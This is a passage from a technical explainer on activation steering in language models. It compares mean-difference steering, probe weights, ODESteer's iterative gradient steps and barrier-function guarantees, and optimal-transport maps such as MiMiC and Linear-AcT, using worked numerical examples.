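Suppose activations are one-dimensional and Gaussian, with mean 2 and variance 1 for the positives, and mean 0 and variance 4 for the negatives. The gradient of the log density ratio is then $a/4 - (a-2) = 2 - 0.75a$. This is 2 at $a = 0$, 0.5 at $a = 2$ and $-1$ at $a = 4$, so it moves the first two activations up and the third down. CAA would move all three up by the same amount.

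Zhao and colleagues also say RepE is likely to raise $h$, but give no density model that has the principal component as its gradient. As the previous section showed, that component can be perpendicular to the mean difference. When it is, moving along it would leave $h$ unchanged in the identity-covariance case.

### Why a probe estimates the same ratio

Logistic regression never models the two densities, but it estimates their ratio. Suppose the training data contain $N_+$ positive and $N_-$ negative activations. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a training activation at $a$ is positive are

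$$\frac{P(\text{positive} \mid a)}{P(\text{negative} \mid a)} = \frac{N_+}{N_-} \cdot \frac{p_+(a)}{p_-(a)}$$

Logistic regression models the logarithm of these odds as $w \cdot a + b$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$h(a) = w \cdot a + b + \log\frac{N_-}{N_+}, \qquad \nabla h(a) = w$$

So steering along a probe's weights means following the gradient of an estimated log-density ratio.

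The last term in $h$ corrects for unequal class sizes. With 3,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, an activation that is equally likely under both distributions has a 75 per cent chance of being a positive example. A well-fitted probe therefore gives it log-odds of 1.10, and the correction of −1.10 makes $h$ zero. The correction moves the boundary between the wanted and unwanted regions, but it is constant, so it does not affect the gradient.

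A probe assumes only that the log-density ratio is linear in $a$, not that activations are Gaussian. The ratio is linear for Gaussians with a shared covariance, and with enough data the probe's weight vector then converges to $S^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$. Training the probe doesn't require inverting $S$, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries when activations have 4,096 dimensions and has no inverse when there are fewer examples than dimensions.

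With so few examples, however, a linear boundary can usually separate the classes perfectly, and the weights grow without limit unless training penalises large ones. This penalty also affects the direction. The analogous change to the discriminant formula adds a multiple of the identity matrix to the covariance. The resulting direction, $(S + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, turns towards the mean difference as $\lambda$ grows. Herbster and colleagues found that probes and mean differences often nearly coincide, which a strong penalty may partly explain. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) derives conditions under which the discriminant direction and the mean difference are close.

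### Matching the positive cloud or raising the odds

Suppose the negative mean is (0, 0), the positive mean is (1, 0), and both classes have covariance

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two numbers tend to rise and fall together. The gradient is

$$S^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-) = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx (2.78, -2.22)$$

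which is about 39 degrees from the mean difference. An angle of this size is realistic: Herbster and colleagues found one about as large for honesty in Qwen3.6 27B.

The gradient is the better direction for detection. The class means are 1.67 standard deviations apart along the gradient but only 1 apart along the mean difference. With equal numbers in each class, the best threshold classifies 80 per cent of activations correctly along the gradient and 69 per cent along the mean difference.

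Which direction is better for steering depends on the aim. Adding (1, 0) to every negative activation moves the negative cloud exactly onto the positive one, because the clouds have the same shape and differ only in position. No multiple of (2.78, −2.22) can do this. When distance is measured relative to the clouds' spread, the closest multiple moves the centre of the negative cloud to (0.56, −0.45) instead of (1, 0).

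However, the gradient raises the odds faster. The table shows the results for an activation steered from the negative mean. It lists the odds that a classifier would assign to the positive class, and the positive density at the new point as a fraction of its peak.

| Distance moved | Odds, mean difference | Odds, gradient | Density, mean difference | Density, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 100% | 74% |
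| 2 | 65 to 1 | 307 to 1 | 25% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1,040 to 1 | 10,750 to 1 | 0.4% | 0.0002% |

Moving far enough in either direction takes the activation out of the region where positive activations lie, but this happens sooner along the gradient because activations vary less in that direction. At a distance of 3, the classifier assigns a probability of almost 1 to the activation being positive, although real positive activations almost never occur there.

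The main advantage of steering along the gradient is that it requires only a small displacement. *Genesis Steering* proves that the shortest path across a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, which here is the direction of the gradient. From the negative mean, the boundary is 0.39 away along the gradient and 0.5 away along the mean difference.

That comparison uses ordinary distance. If we instead measure a push relative to how much activations normally vary in its direction, the direction of steepest ascent becomes $S\,\nabla h$, which is the mean difference again. So the choice between the two directions depends on which measure of distance better predicts the damage a push does inside the network, and we can't determine this from the density ratio.

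The two aims also rest on different assumptions. Zhao and colleagues criticise CAA for relying on strong assumptions about the distributions. Treating the mean difference as a density-ratio gradient requires those assumptions, but shifting one cloud of activations onto another requires only that the clouds have the same shape. Im and Li's proof that the mean difference minimises the average squared error doesn't assume that the shapes match.

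*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) comes close to directly testing whether separability alone determines how well a direction steers. The experiments gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct conflicting instructions, such as to answer in JSON and in plain text, and used steering to change which one it followed. One direction was the "IID mass-mean", a name that usually refers to the mean difference multiplied by the inverse covariance. If separability alone mattered, this direction should have done best. It reached a success score of only 0.156, against 0.530 for the study's main direction, and it caused refusals and repetition. These side effects would be expected if the activations had left their usual region, although the scores alone don't establish that. The test covered one model and four kinds of conflict, with 768 generations per setting.

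### When no fixed vector works

Suppose each activation has two numbers, x and y. The positives have xy above 0, so x and y have the same sign, and the negatives have xy below 0. Each class is symmetric about the origin, so for every activation at (2, 1) there is another in the same class at (−2, −1). Both class means are then (0, 0), and the mean difference is zero. Logistic regression also gives weights of zero, because any nonzero weights that improve the prediction for one activation worsen it at least as much for its mirror image.

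Yet the function $h(a) = xy$ separates the classes perfectly. Its gradient is $(y, x)$, which depends on the activation. At (2, −1) the gradient is (−1, 2), and adding it once gives (1, 1). At (−2, 1) it is (1, −2), and adding it gives (−1, −1). Both activations reach a positive region, but they move in opposite directions. A step that is too large overshoots: adding three times the gradient to (2, −1) gives (−1, 5), where $h$ is negative again. Taking several small steps and recomputing the direction at each one avoids this.

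Because these classes don't overlap, their true log-density ratio is infinite, and xy matches only its sign. If the classes are instead overlapping Gaussians with mean zero, variances of 1, and a correlation between x and y of 0.8 for positives and −0.8 for negatives, the log-density ratio is proportional to xy, with $h(a) = 4.44\,xy$. This is an example of the unequal-covariance case.

Real concepts may also be hard to read linearly. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that activations encode nonlinearly and for which mean-difference steering fails. Across 24 families of concepts, steering had stronger effects where a measure of linear accessibility was higher. This suggests that fixed vectors have limits, but it doesn't show that a nonlinear steering field would succeed on the same concepts.

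### Polynomial features and count sketches

Zhao and colleagues make the estimate nonlinear by transforming each activation before they train the classifier. Their method, ODESteer, uses

$$h(a) = w \cdot \phi(a) + b, \qquad \nabla h(a) = J_\phi(a)^\top w$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed map from an activation to a longer list of features, and $J_\phi(a)$ is the matrix of derivatives of those features. Training is still ordinary logistic regression, and $b$ includes the correction for class sizes. In the example above, the features could be $x^2$, $xy$ and $y^2$, with weights 0, 1 and 0.

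ODESteer uses polynomial features of degree 2, which include each number in the activation and every product of two of them. These features can represent $h$ exactly for any two Gaussians, because the log of a Gaussian density is quadratic. But an activation with 4,096 numbers has 16.8 million such products, or 8.4 million without duplicates. Storing those 8.4 million for 10,000 examples would take about 336 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Degree 3 would give about 69 billion products before removing duplicates.

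A count sketch compresses a long vector into $D$ numbers. It assigns each entry to one of $D$ buckets at random, gives it a random sign, and adds up the entries in each bucket. For example, the vector (3, 5, 2, 7) can be sketched with two buckets. If the first and third entries go into one bucket with signs + and −, and the second and fourth go into the other with signs − and +, the sketch is (3 − 2, −5 + 7), or (1, 2). Applying the same buckets and signs to two vectors preserves their dot product on average, because the random signs make the errors from shared buckets cancel.

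Sketching the products this way would still require computing all 16.8 million of them. *Tensor Sketch* (Pham and Pagh, 2025) avoids that step with a method the pair first published in 2013. The method makes two independent count sketches of the activation and combines them by circular convolution, which a fast Fourier transform computes quickly. This gives the same result as putting each product $a_i a_j$ into the bucket whose number is the sum of the bucket numbers of $a_i$ and $a_j$, wrapping around after $D$. For an activation with $d$ numbers, the running time grows with $d + D \log D$ instead of $d^2$.

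They also bound the error. For degree $p$ and vectors of length one, the variance of the estimated dot product between two sets of features is at most

$$\frac{3^p - 1}{D}$$

Zhao and colleagues use 8,000 random features for every model and dataset. With $p = 2$, the bound is 0.001, so the standard deviation is at most about 0.03 for a quantity that lies between 0 and 1.

Because of this compression, each of the 8,000 features mixes about 2,100 products, so the classifier can't give a weight to one product alone. If the classes differed in only one of the 16.8 million products, as they differ only in xy in the example above, the sketch would probably hide that difference. The method is better suited to differences spread over many products.

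The other settings favour linear terms. The features approximate the kernel $(0.1\, a \cdot a' + 1)^2$, where a kernel is a measure of similarity between two activations, here $a$ and $a'$. For activations of length one with cosine similarity $s$, this expands to

$$1 + 0.2\,s + 0.01\,s^2$$

The linear term has 20 times the weight of the squared one. A classifier trained with a penalty on large weights will rely on the linear term wherever it can, so the learned field may vary less between activations than one would expect from a polynomial.

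Zhao and colleagues also scale each activation to length one before computing the features, for numerical stability, so $h$ depends only on an activation's direction and the gradient of $h$ is at right angles to the activation. The scaling probably discards little information, because Dalili and colleagues found that in four models the standard deviation of last-token activation lengths was only 2.5 to 7.3 per cent of the average. They also note that ODESteer's features ignore length, while its updates are straight-line additions, which can change length. A step of length $T$ at right angles to an activation $a$ increases its length to $\sqrt{\|a\|^2 + T^2}$.

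Dalili and colleagues use another nonlinear estimate, built from kernels centred on the recorded activations. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* uses no classifier and takes the difference between the two classes' means of nonlinear random features. This would work on the xy example if the features included the product xy, because its average is positive in one class and negative in the other.

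### High odds where there is little data

Because $h$ compares two densities, it can be high where both are tiny. Swapping the variances in the single-number example gives the positives mean 2 and variance 4, and the negatives mean 0 and variance 1. The gradient is now $0.75a + 0.5$, which is negative below −0.67, so an activation at −2 moves down, away from the positive mean. At −4 the positive density is about 17 times the negative density, because the wider distribution has the thicker tail, but it is only about 1 per cent of its peak.

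Zhao and colleagues prove that following their field raises $h$ almost everywhere. They also plotted $h$ for 100 negative activations from TruthfulQA and found that it rose consistently along their paths. Following the gradient of the fitted $h$ raises it by construction, so neither result shows that the activations ended up among the positive ones. Activations pushed outside their natural distribution can degrade the text, as Xenos and colleagues also warn.

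The fitted $h$ is also least reliable away from the data, where few examples constrain it. Steering often uses the gradient of $h$ there, at points between the two clouds of activations or beyond them. Classification accuracy tests only the value of $h$ at activations like the recorded ones, so an accurate classifier can still have a poor gradient elsewhere. More data should help, but the theory is incomplete even for kernel estimates. Dalili and colleagues show that, in a limiting case, their field reduces to the gradient of a kernel-estimated density ratio, but they leave open whether that gradient converges to the true one as the number of examples grows.

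### Separating activations and changing behaviour

Even a perfect estimate of $h$ would describe only where activations lie, and steering also depends on how the later layers respond. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, work out that response for a small push $v$. Let $r_c$ be a vector with a 1 for each vocabulary token that expresses concept $c$ and a 0 for every other token. Let $p$ be the model's next-token probabilities, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the output logits with respect to the activation. To first order, the push changes the total probability of the concept's tokens by

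$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\cdot\;\sigma_p(r_c)\;\cdot\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r_c, Jv)$$

where the standard deviations and the correlation are taken over the vocabulary, weighted by $p$. The first factor, capacity, measures how much the push changes the output at all. The second, responsiveness, is close to zero when the concept's tokens are very unlikely in the context or already almost certain. The third, alignment, measures whether the change favours those tokens over others. None of these factors involves the density ratio.

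Shafran and Geva compared mean differences with probe weights for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The median effective number of directions to which the models were sensitive at a given activation was between 23 and 47, about 1 per cent of the dimensions. For pushes of equal length, mean differences had 26.4 per cent more capacity than probe weights. A probe is trained to classify, so its weights can include any direction that improves classification, even one that only cancels noise, whether or not the later layers respond to it.

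To test this explanation, they trained probes that could use only the 128 directions with the highest average capacity. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent, but steering improved by a median of between 17 per cent for Llama and 118 per cent for Gemma. They tried 14 steering strengths for every method and chose the best by cross-validation, so poorly tuned strengths are unlikely to explain the gain. The restricted probes often did only about as well as the mean difference, which suggests the restriction mostly repaired a weakness of probes.

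The direction that best detects a behaviour can differ from the one that best controls it, and the size of the difference depends on the behaviour. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that the angle between them was close to 0 degrees for output format but about 83 degrees for hallucination, meaning answers about things that don't exist. The pattern held in three model families.

Separation can still help predict whether steering will work. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that simple separation statistics strongly predict how well CAA works across several model families and datasets, in line with Braun's results for 36 behaviours. In its synthetic experiments, the same statistics indicated whether the recovered direction matched the true one. The evidence from real models is correlational and limited to CAA. It supports using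 separation to judge which behaviours a mean difference can steer, but not choosing the direction that separates the classes best.

A score for the model's behaviour can also replace the density ratio. Zhao and colleagues include output optimisation in their framework by setting $h(a) = s(a) - \varepsilon$, where $s$ predicts how good the resulting output will be and $\varepsilon$ is the lowest acceptable score. When $s$ is wrong, steering can be ineffective or harmful.

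## Replacing one large step with many small ones

When the log-density ratio h is nonlinear, its gradient changes as the activation moves, so a direction computed at the start of a large step may be wrong by the end. ODESteer, the method of Zhao and colleagues, moves the activation a short way, recomputes the gradient and repeats. The procedure comes from numerical methods for solving differential equations, and we can use the same theory to determine when small steps help and when they make no difference.

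### Steering as a differential equation

Imagine that steering moves an activation continuously instead of all at once. Let a(t) be its position at time t, starting from the unsteered activation a(0). The steering field sets its velocity:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = v(a)$$

Time here measures how much steering the activation has received so far and is unrelated to the text the model is writing. The motion stops at t = T, where T is the steering strength.

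Most equations like this have no convenient exact solution, so programs approximate the path. Euler's method computes the velocity at the current point, follows it in a straight line for a short time, then computes it again. With K steps the rule is

$$a_{k+1} = a_k + \frac{T}{K}\, v(a_k)$$

If K is 1, this is a + T·v(a), the ordinary steering update. Zhao and colleagues therefore interpret activation addition as a single Euler step that covers the whole distance.

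*From Euler to Dormand-Prince* (2026), which describes such solvers for generative models, compares Euler's method to following a curved road by compass and taking a new bearing only at each stop. The error in one step is about half the path's acceleration times the square of the step length. Taking ten steps instead of one makes the error in each step about a hundred times smaller, so the total error over all ten is about ten times smaller.

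The later layers run only after the last step, and they receive one edited vector per token, as they do with CAA. So ten small steps still produce a single displacement. They can only help if that displacement is better than the one the starting gradient would have given.

Zhao and colleagues describe their method as a form of feedback control, because the direction responds to the activation as it moves, and CAA as open-loop control, because its direction never changes. However, the feedback depends only on the activation's position under the fitted h, not on a measurement of what the model is about to write.

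### When extra steps change nothing

If v is constant, K steps of length T/K add up to exactly T·v. The path is a straight line, so Euler's method makes no error on it. The example in the first section moved (2, −1, 1) to (2, 3, −2) in one step, with v = (0, 0.8, −0.6) and T = 5. Taking five steps of length 1 instead leads to the same point.

For CAA, steering with the weights of a linear probe, and every other fixed-vector method, one large step has the same effect as many small steps that add up to it. Dalili and colleagues note that CAA's single update is the exact solution of its differential equation. Zhao and colleagues list reliance on one-step steering as a limitation of earlier methods, including these, but that criticism can't apply to a fixed vector. If CAA steers badly, the cause is its direction or its strength, and splitting the step would fix neither.

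One step can also be exact when the field gives each activation its own direction, as long as that direction stays the same along the activation's path. The path is then a straight line. A method can therefore adapt the direction to each activation and still use a single step. Recomputing the direction helps only if the field's direction changes along the path, and the benefit depends on how sharply it changes.

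### The ODESteer algorithm

ODESteer runs as follows:

1. Fit h to the recorded positive and negative activations, using logistic regression on polynomial features as described in the previous section.
2. When the model generates a token, take its activation at the chosen layer.
3. Compute the gradient of h at that activation and divide it by its own length, which gives a direction of length one.
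4. Move the activation a distance of T/10 in that direction.
5. Repeat the last two operations until the activation has moved ten times, then pass it to the remaining layers.

The fitting happens once for each model and task, and the rest happens for every new token. In symbols, the steering field is

$$v(a) = \frac{\nabla h(a)}{\|\nabla h(a)\|}$$

Dividing the gradient of h by its length prevents very large moves where h is steep. It also makes T easy to interpret, because T is the total distance the activation travels. If the path curves, the activation ends up less than T from where it started.

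The drawback of this division is that ODESteer adapts the direction of steering to each activation but not the strength. It moves an activation already far inside the wanted region as far as one far outside it, and it keeps taking full-length steps near a peak of h, where h can increase little further.

Zhao and colleagues found that ten Euler steps were enough, and that a solver that evaluates the field four times per step barely changed their scores. The table gives their range of T for each model and the speed they measured on 100 TruthfulQA questions.

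| Model | T | Length of each step | Tokens per second, unsteered | Tokens per second, ODESteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 20–23 | 2.0–2.3 | 117.7 | 107.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 3–4 | 0.3–0.4 | 116.3 | 105.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4–6 | 0.4–0.6 | 114.8 | 106.8 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, Dalili and colleagues list a range of 13 to 16.

ODESteer slows generation by 7 per cent on Llama and about 9 per cent on the other two models. On Llama, all ten steps together add roughly 0.66 milliseconds per token, while CAA's slowdown was within the noise. Two methods that use neural networks to compute the edit were slower than ODESteer: RE-Control reached 99.9 and TruthFlow 62.3.

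In one published example of the kind of change Zhao and colleagues want, the prompt was a question about which books are still banned in France. Unsteered Falcon-7B's output listed the Bible and the Koran. With ODESteer, the output was that neither is banned and that France bans very few books.

### One step and three steps compared

The function h = xy from the previous section shows what recomputing the direction does. Its gradient at (x, y) is (y, x). We start at (2, −1), where h is −2, and set T = 3.

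The gradient there is (−1, 2), with length 2.24, so the direction is (−0.45, 0.89). A single step of length 3 gives

$$(2, -1) + 3 \cdot (-0.447,\ 0.894) \approx (0.66,\ 1.68)$$

where h is about 1.1. The activation has reached the positive region, but it has also lost most of its first coordinate. Lowering x was useful at the start, when y was negative. Once y is positive, lowering x reduces the product, and the single step keeps doing it.

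Three steps of length 1 correct this along the way:

| After step | Position | h | Next direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2.00, −1.00) | −2.00 | (−0.45, 0.89) |
| 1 | (1.55, −0.11) | −0.16 | (−0.07, 1.00) |
| 2 | (1.49, 0.89) | 1.32 | (0.51, 0.86) |
| 3 | (2.00, 1.75) | 3.50 | – |

By the third step, the direction for x has changed sign. The activation ends with h at about 3.5, three times its value after the single step.

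More steps bring the result closer to the exact path, which here follows a hyperbola and ends near (2.48, 1.77).

| Steps | End point | h | Distance from the exact end point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.66, 1.68) | 1.1 | 1.82 |
| 3 | (2.00, 1.75) | 3.5 | 0.48 |
| 10 | (2.34, 1.77) | 4.1 | 0.14 |
| Exact path | (2.48, 1.77) | 4.4 | 0 |

The error shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of steps, as the theory predicts, and most of the gain in h comes from the first few steps.

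When the strength is raised to T = 5, the single step lands at (−0.24, 3.47), where h is about −0.8, back on the unwanted side. Five steps of length 1 reach (3.34, 3.23), where h is 10.8.

Even so, a single straight move of length 3 from (2, −1) to about (3.35, 1.68) reaches a higher h than the exact path does, 5.6 compared with 4.4. The gradient at the starting point doesn't point in that direction. So the one-step result was poor because its direction came only from local information, and small steps are one of several remedies. A method that could predict the right displacement from the start would need only one step.

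### Steps at right angles to the activation

Unlike the steps in this example, ODESteer's steps are at right angles to the activation, because it scales each activation to length one before computing the features. This holds only if the gradient takes the scaling into account, and Zhao and colleagues' formulas don't show whether it does. Dalili and colleagues, who extended the ODESteer code for their own experiments, describe the scaling as part of the feature map and take the gradient through the whole map.

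On that description, h(a) = g(u), where u is the activation divided by its length and g is a polynomial. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla h(a) = \frac{1}{\|a\|}\,(I - uu^\top)\,\nabla g(u)$$

The matrix in the middle removes whatever part of the gradient lies along the activation.

The previous section gave the increase in length that one such step causes. With several steps the increase is smaller, and after K of them

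$$\|a_K\|^2 = \|a_0\|^2 + \frac{T^2}{K}$$

If an activation has length 10 and T = 5, one step stretches it to 11.2, a 12 per cent increase, while ten steps stretch it to 10.1. With infinitely many steps, the length would not change and steering would be a pure rotation. The number of steps therefore affects the activation's length as well as the accuracy of the direction. A test that compares one step with ten at the same T also compares activations of different lengths, and a longer activation makes the updates that later layers add to it relatively smaller.

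Redoing the earlier example with scaled activations shows both effects. The function h becomes xy/(x² + y²), which can't exceed 0.5. Starting from (2, −1), which has length 2.24, one step of length 3 leads to a point with h = 0.40 and length 3.74. Three steps of length 1 lead to a point with h = 0.49 and length 2.83. The two endpoints differ much less in h than before, but still differ considerably in length.

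The gap in direction may also be small in real models because, as the previous section explained, ODESteer's settings give the linear term far more weight than the squared one. If h were purely linear in u, one step and ten steps would both stay in the plane that contains the activation and the weight vector. They would differ only in how far they turned the activation and how much they stretched it. For the activation of length 10, the turns would be 27 and 28 degrees, respectively. This would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that extra steps bring a mild gain that soon levels off.

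Scaling may also explain why T varies so much between models. If h depends only on an activation's direction, the effect of T depends on its size relative to the activation's length, because a path of length T turns the activation by at most T/‖a‖ radians. Falcon's T is five to eight times Mistral's, possibly only because its activations are longer at the chosen layer.

### What a barrier function guarantees

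Zhao and colleagues justify their field with barrier functions, which engineers use to keep systems such as vehicles out of dangerous states. The desired region contains the activations where h(a) ≥ 0. It is *forward invariant* if a path that is inside it never leaves.

By the chain rule, the rate at which h changes along a path is

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \nabla h(a) \cdot v(a)$$

If h always increases along a path, the path can't leave the region where h is zero or more, because h would have to fall below zero. ODESteer moves along the normalised gradient of h, so h increases at a rate equal to the gradient's length, ‖∇h‖, which is positive wherever the gradient isn't zero.

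That part of the guarantee is sound for the continuous path. But Zhao and colleagues' proposition, which they present as a simplified form of results from control theory, also states that any path will eventually enter the region. This doesn't follow, because a quantity can rise forever without reaching zero. For example, the sequence −2, −1.5, −1.25, −1.125, … increases at every step but never passes −1. To guarantee entry, the rate of increase has to stay above some fixed positive number c. A path that starts at h₀ below zero then enters the region by time |h₀|/c. On ODESteer's project page, Zhao and colleagues claim only that the activation stays in the region.

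The problem can arise with exactly the kind of h that ODESteer fits. Suppose activations have two numbers, and let x be the first number after scaling to length one. Take

$$h = x^2 + 0.2x - 0.9$$

The wanted region includes (1, 0), where h is 0.3. An activation that starts at (−0.8, 0.6) has an h of −0.42. Following the gradient increases h the whole way, but it moves the activation towards (−1, 0), a local maximum where h is −0.1, and the activation gets no further.

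Zhao and colleagues prove that the rate is positive "almost everywhere", meaning everywhere except on a set with zero volume. In this example the gradient is zero in only four directions, so the condition holds. These exceptions still matter because the paths lead to them. Any smooth h that depends only on direction has at least one peak, where its gradient is zero, and some have a second peak where h is negative. The proof assumes that the gradient vanishes only if the weight vector or the Jacobian is zero, but their product can be zero even when both are nonzero.

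Fixed vectors do better on this test. For a linear probe, h rises at a constant rate of ‖w‖² as the activation moves along the weights w, so strong enough steering moves every activation into the region and keeps it there. The same is true of CAA with its corresponding h. The guarantee is therefore no reason to prefer ODESteer to the simpler methods, and any advantage has to come from a better h.

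Control engineers now usually work with a different condition. *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (2025) explains that modern barrier functions add a term that depends on h itself. In the simplest case the requirement is

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h$$

for some positive γ. Inside the region the right-hand side is negative, so h may fall, though ever more slowly as it nears zero. Outside, the right-hand side is positive, and h has to rise at a rate proportional to its distance below zero. With γ = 1, an h of −2 must rise to at least −0.1 within three units of time. Under certain assumptions the region then attracts paths from outside as well as holding those inside. The condition also permits many more controllers, including ones that leave the system alone when it is already safe. ODESteer instead pushes h up everywhere, however high it already is.

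The guarantee also assumes continuous motion, which gives small steps an advantage. In the previous section's one-dimensional example, the positives have mean 2 and variance 1, and the negatives have mean 0 and variance 4. h is positive between about 0.76 and 4.57 and peaks near 2.67, so an activation at 1 is already in the wanted region. One normalised step with T = 5 moves it to 6, outside that region, where h is −2.8. Ten steps of 0.5 move it towards the peak, where it alternates between 2.5 and 3 and finishes at 3, with h at 1.3. It can't settle at the peak because every step has the same length, but it stays in the wanted region.

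The guarantee that an activation stays in the region applies only over the steering time t, which ends at T. When the model generates another token, it computes a new activation, which may start well outside the region, and steering begins again. The guarantee therefore doesn't ensure that an answer stays truthful from one sentence to the next.

### Why a higher h need not mean better text

The barrier argument applies only to the fitted h, not to the model's behaviour. Its guarantee holds even if the classifier has learned an unintended difference between the examples, such as answer length.

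Even with a perfect classifier, there is little reason to keep increasing h. In the xy example, if the classes are the overlapping Gaussians from the previous section, with correlations of 0.8 and −0.8, a single step reaches odds of about 140 to 1 in favour of the positive class. Three steps raise the odds to more than 5 million to 1, but this increase is unlikely to make a meaningful difference to the text. The positive density is 13 per cent of its peak after both one step and three, 6 per cent after ten, and 4 per cent at the end of the exact path. Beyond three steps, a more accurate solution gives a higher h at a point where real positive activations are rarer.

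Experiments on language models also support this. Raising T lengthens the path, and on the continuous path this can only increase h. But Zhao and colleagues found that a T that was too large made Llama 3.1 8B's answers worse on TruthfulQA, and Dalili and colleagues found that increasing T sharply lowered ODESteer's win rate on UltraFeedback for Mistral and Llama.

One published example shows what can go wrong with ODESteer. Asked what kind of chicken is a mammal, the unsteered model explained that chickens are birds. With ODESteer, it listed several options, including a fast food restaurant and a supermarket, and chose "cowbird" as the best answer. This is a single example from a paper that proposes a rival method, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

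## Transport maps, rotations and learned flows that adapt to each activation

Some steering rules compute an activation's whole displacement at once from its starting position, whereas ODESteer moves it in small steps. Some of these rules use linear maps, and others use rotations. Researchers have also trained neural networks to move activations. COBRAS combines rotation with repeated steps.

### Moving one cloud onto the other

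Optimal transport is the study of how to move one distribution onto another with the least total movement. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, derived a steering method called MiMiC that is closely related to it. Its inputs are the mean and covariance matrix of each class, and it replaces a negative activation with

$$\tilde a = \mu_+ + W(a - \mu_-), \qquad W = S_-^{-1/2}\left(S_-^{1/2} S_+ S_-^{1/2}\right)^{1/2} S_-^{-1/2}$$

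The matrix W stretches or squeezes the negative cloud so that its covariance matches the positive cloud's, and the rest of the formula centres it on the positive mean. If the two covariances are equal, W is the identity and the map reduces to adding the mean difference. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) uses this special case to justify mean-difference steering.

The overlapping Gaussians from the xy example, with correlations of 0.8 and −0.8, show what the covariances add. The mean difference is zero, so CAA does nothing. MiMiC's map is

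$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 5/3 & 4/3 \\ 4/3 & 5/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

which sends (2, −1) to (2, 1) and (−2, 1) to (−2, −1). Both activations reach the positive region in one step, moving in opposite directions. They also remain as typical as they were: the positive density at (2, 1) is 8 per cent of its peak, the same as the negative density at (2, −1).

MiMiC can match means and covariances as long as the covariance matrices have full rank, meaning that activations vary in every direction, although Zhao and colleagues criticise it for restrictive assumptions. It needs to assume Gaussian distributions only for the stronger claim that its map carries one whole distribution onto the other while moving activations as little as possible on average.

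With 4,096-dimensional activations, full rank requires more than 4,096 examples per class, and W has 16.8 million entries. For classification experiments on Llama 2, Singh and colleagues first compressed the activations to 768 dimensions.

The map is meant for negative activations, so when generating text, Singh and colleagues applied it only to activations closer to the negative mean than to the positive one. They tested it on toxicity in GPT-2 Large, editing the last hidden layer. A plain mean shift reduced the share of completions rated toxic from 25 per cent to 16 and raised perplexity from 24.7 to 28.0. MiMiC reduced the toxic share to 9 per cent and raised perplexity to 30.7.

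Part of MiMiC's lead may come from moving activations further than the plain shift does. Singh and colleagues prove that, of all the affine maps that give the two classes the same mean, the plain shift moves activations least. MiMiC is one of those maps, so on average it moves them at least as far.

### One coordinate at a time

Linear-AcT, from Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, avoids the large matrix by treating every number in the activation separately. For a single number, optimal transport keeps values in order: the lowest negative value goes to the lowest positive value, the second lowest to the second lowest, and so on. Linear-AcT fits a straight line through these pairs:

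$$T(a) = \omega a + \beta, \qquad \omega = \frac{\sum_i \tilde a_{(i)} \tilde b_{(i)}}{\sum_i \tilde a_{(i)}^2}, \qquad \beta = \bar b - \omega \bar a$$

Here $\tilde a_{(i)}$ and $\tilde b_{(i)}$ are the sorted negative and positive values, each with its own average subtracted, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the averages. If the negative values are 0, 2 and 4 and the positive ones are 3, 4 and 5, the slope is 0.5 and the map is 0.5a + 3. It sends 0, 2 and 4 exactly to 3, 4 and 5. A mean shift would add 2 to each and send 4 to 6, above every positive value. (The formula printed by Rodríguez and colleagues has $\tilde b^2$ in the denominator. That would give a slope of 2 here and doesn't solve their own least-squares problem.)

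The slope differs from 1 when the two classes have different spreads. Rodríguez and colleagues found such differences between toxic and non-toxic sentences in Gemma 2 2B.

Linear-AcT's strength setting, λ, runs from 0 to 1 and mixes the original value with the mapped one:

$$\tilde a = (1 - \lambda)\,a + \lambda\,T(a)$$

At λ = 1 the value moves all the way to its mapped value, so λ has the same meaning in every model and layer. The method maps every value when inducing a concept, but when suppressing a behaviour it maps only values within the range of the recorded negatives, because a line fitted to a few hundred examples may be wrong outside that range.

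Rodríguez and colleagues average each example's activations over its tokens and fit maps for many layers, one layer at a time. After fitting a layer's maps, they run the examples through the edited layer before fitting the next, so that each map accounts for the earlier edits. According to *Steering by Influence* (2026), they made the edits after the layer norms in Gemma and after two of the MLP's weight matrices in Llama.

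Linear-AcT need not slow generation, because an engineer can build its affine map into the model by changing the weights and bias of a neighbouring linear layer. This works only where the map applies to every value, since a linear layer can't restrict the map to values within a range.

Linear-AcT maps each coordinate separately, so it can't account for how coordinates vary together. In the xy example, x has the same distribution in both classes, and so does y. Both maps are therefore the identity, and (2, −1) stays where it is.

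### Setting a position instead of pushing

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, proposed a simpler change to CAA in October 2026. They keep the mean difference as the direction, but they move each activation to a chosen position along it instead of pushing all of them by the same amount. With u as the mean difference scaled to length one, the rule is

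$$\tilde a = a + \big(u \cdot (t - a)\big)\,u, \qquad t = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,\mu_+ + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,\mu_-$$

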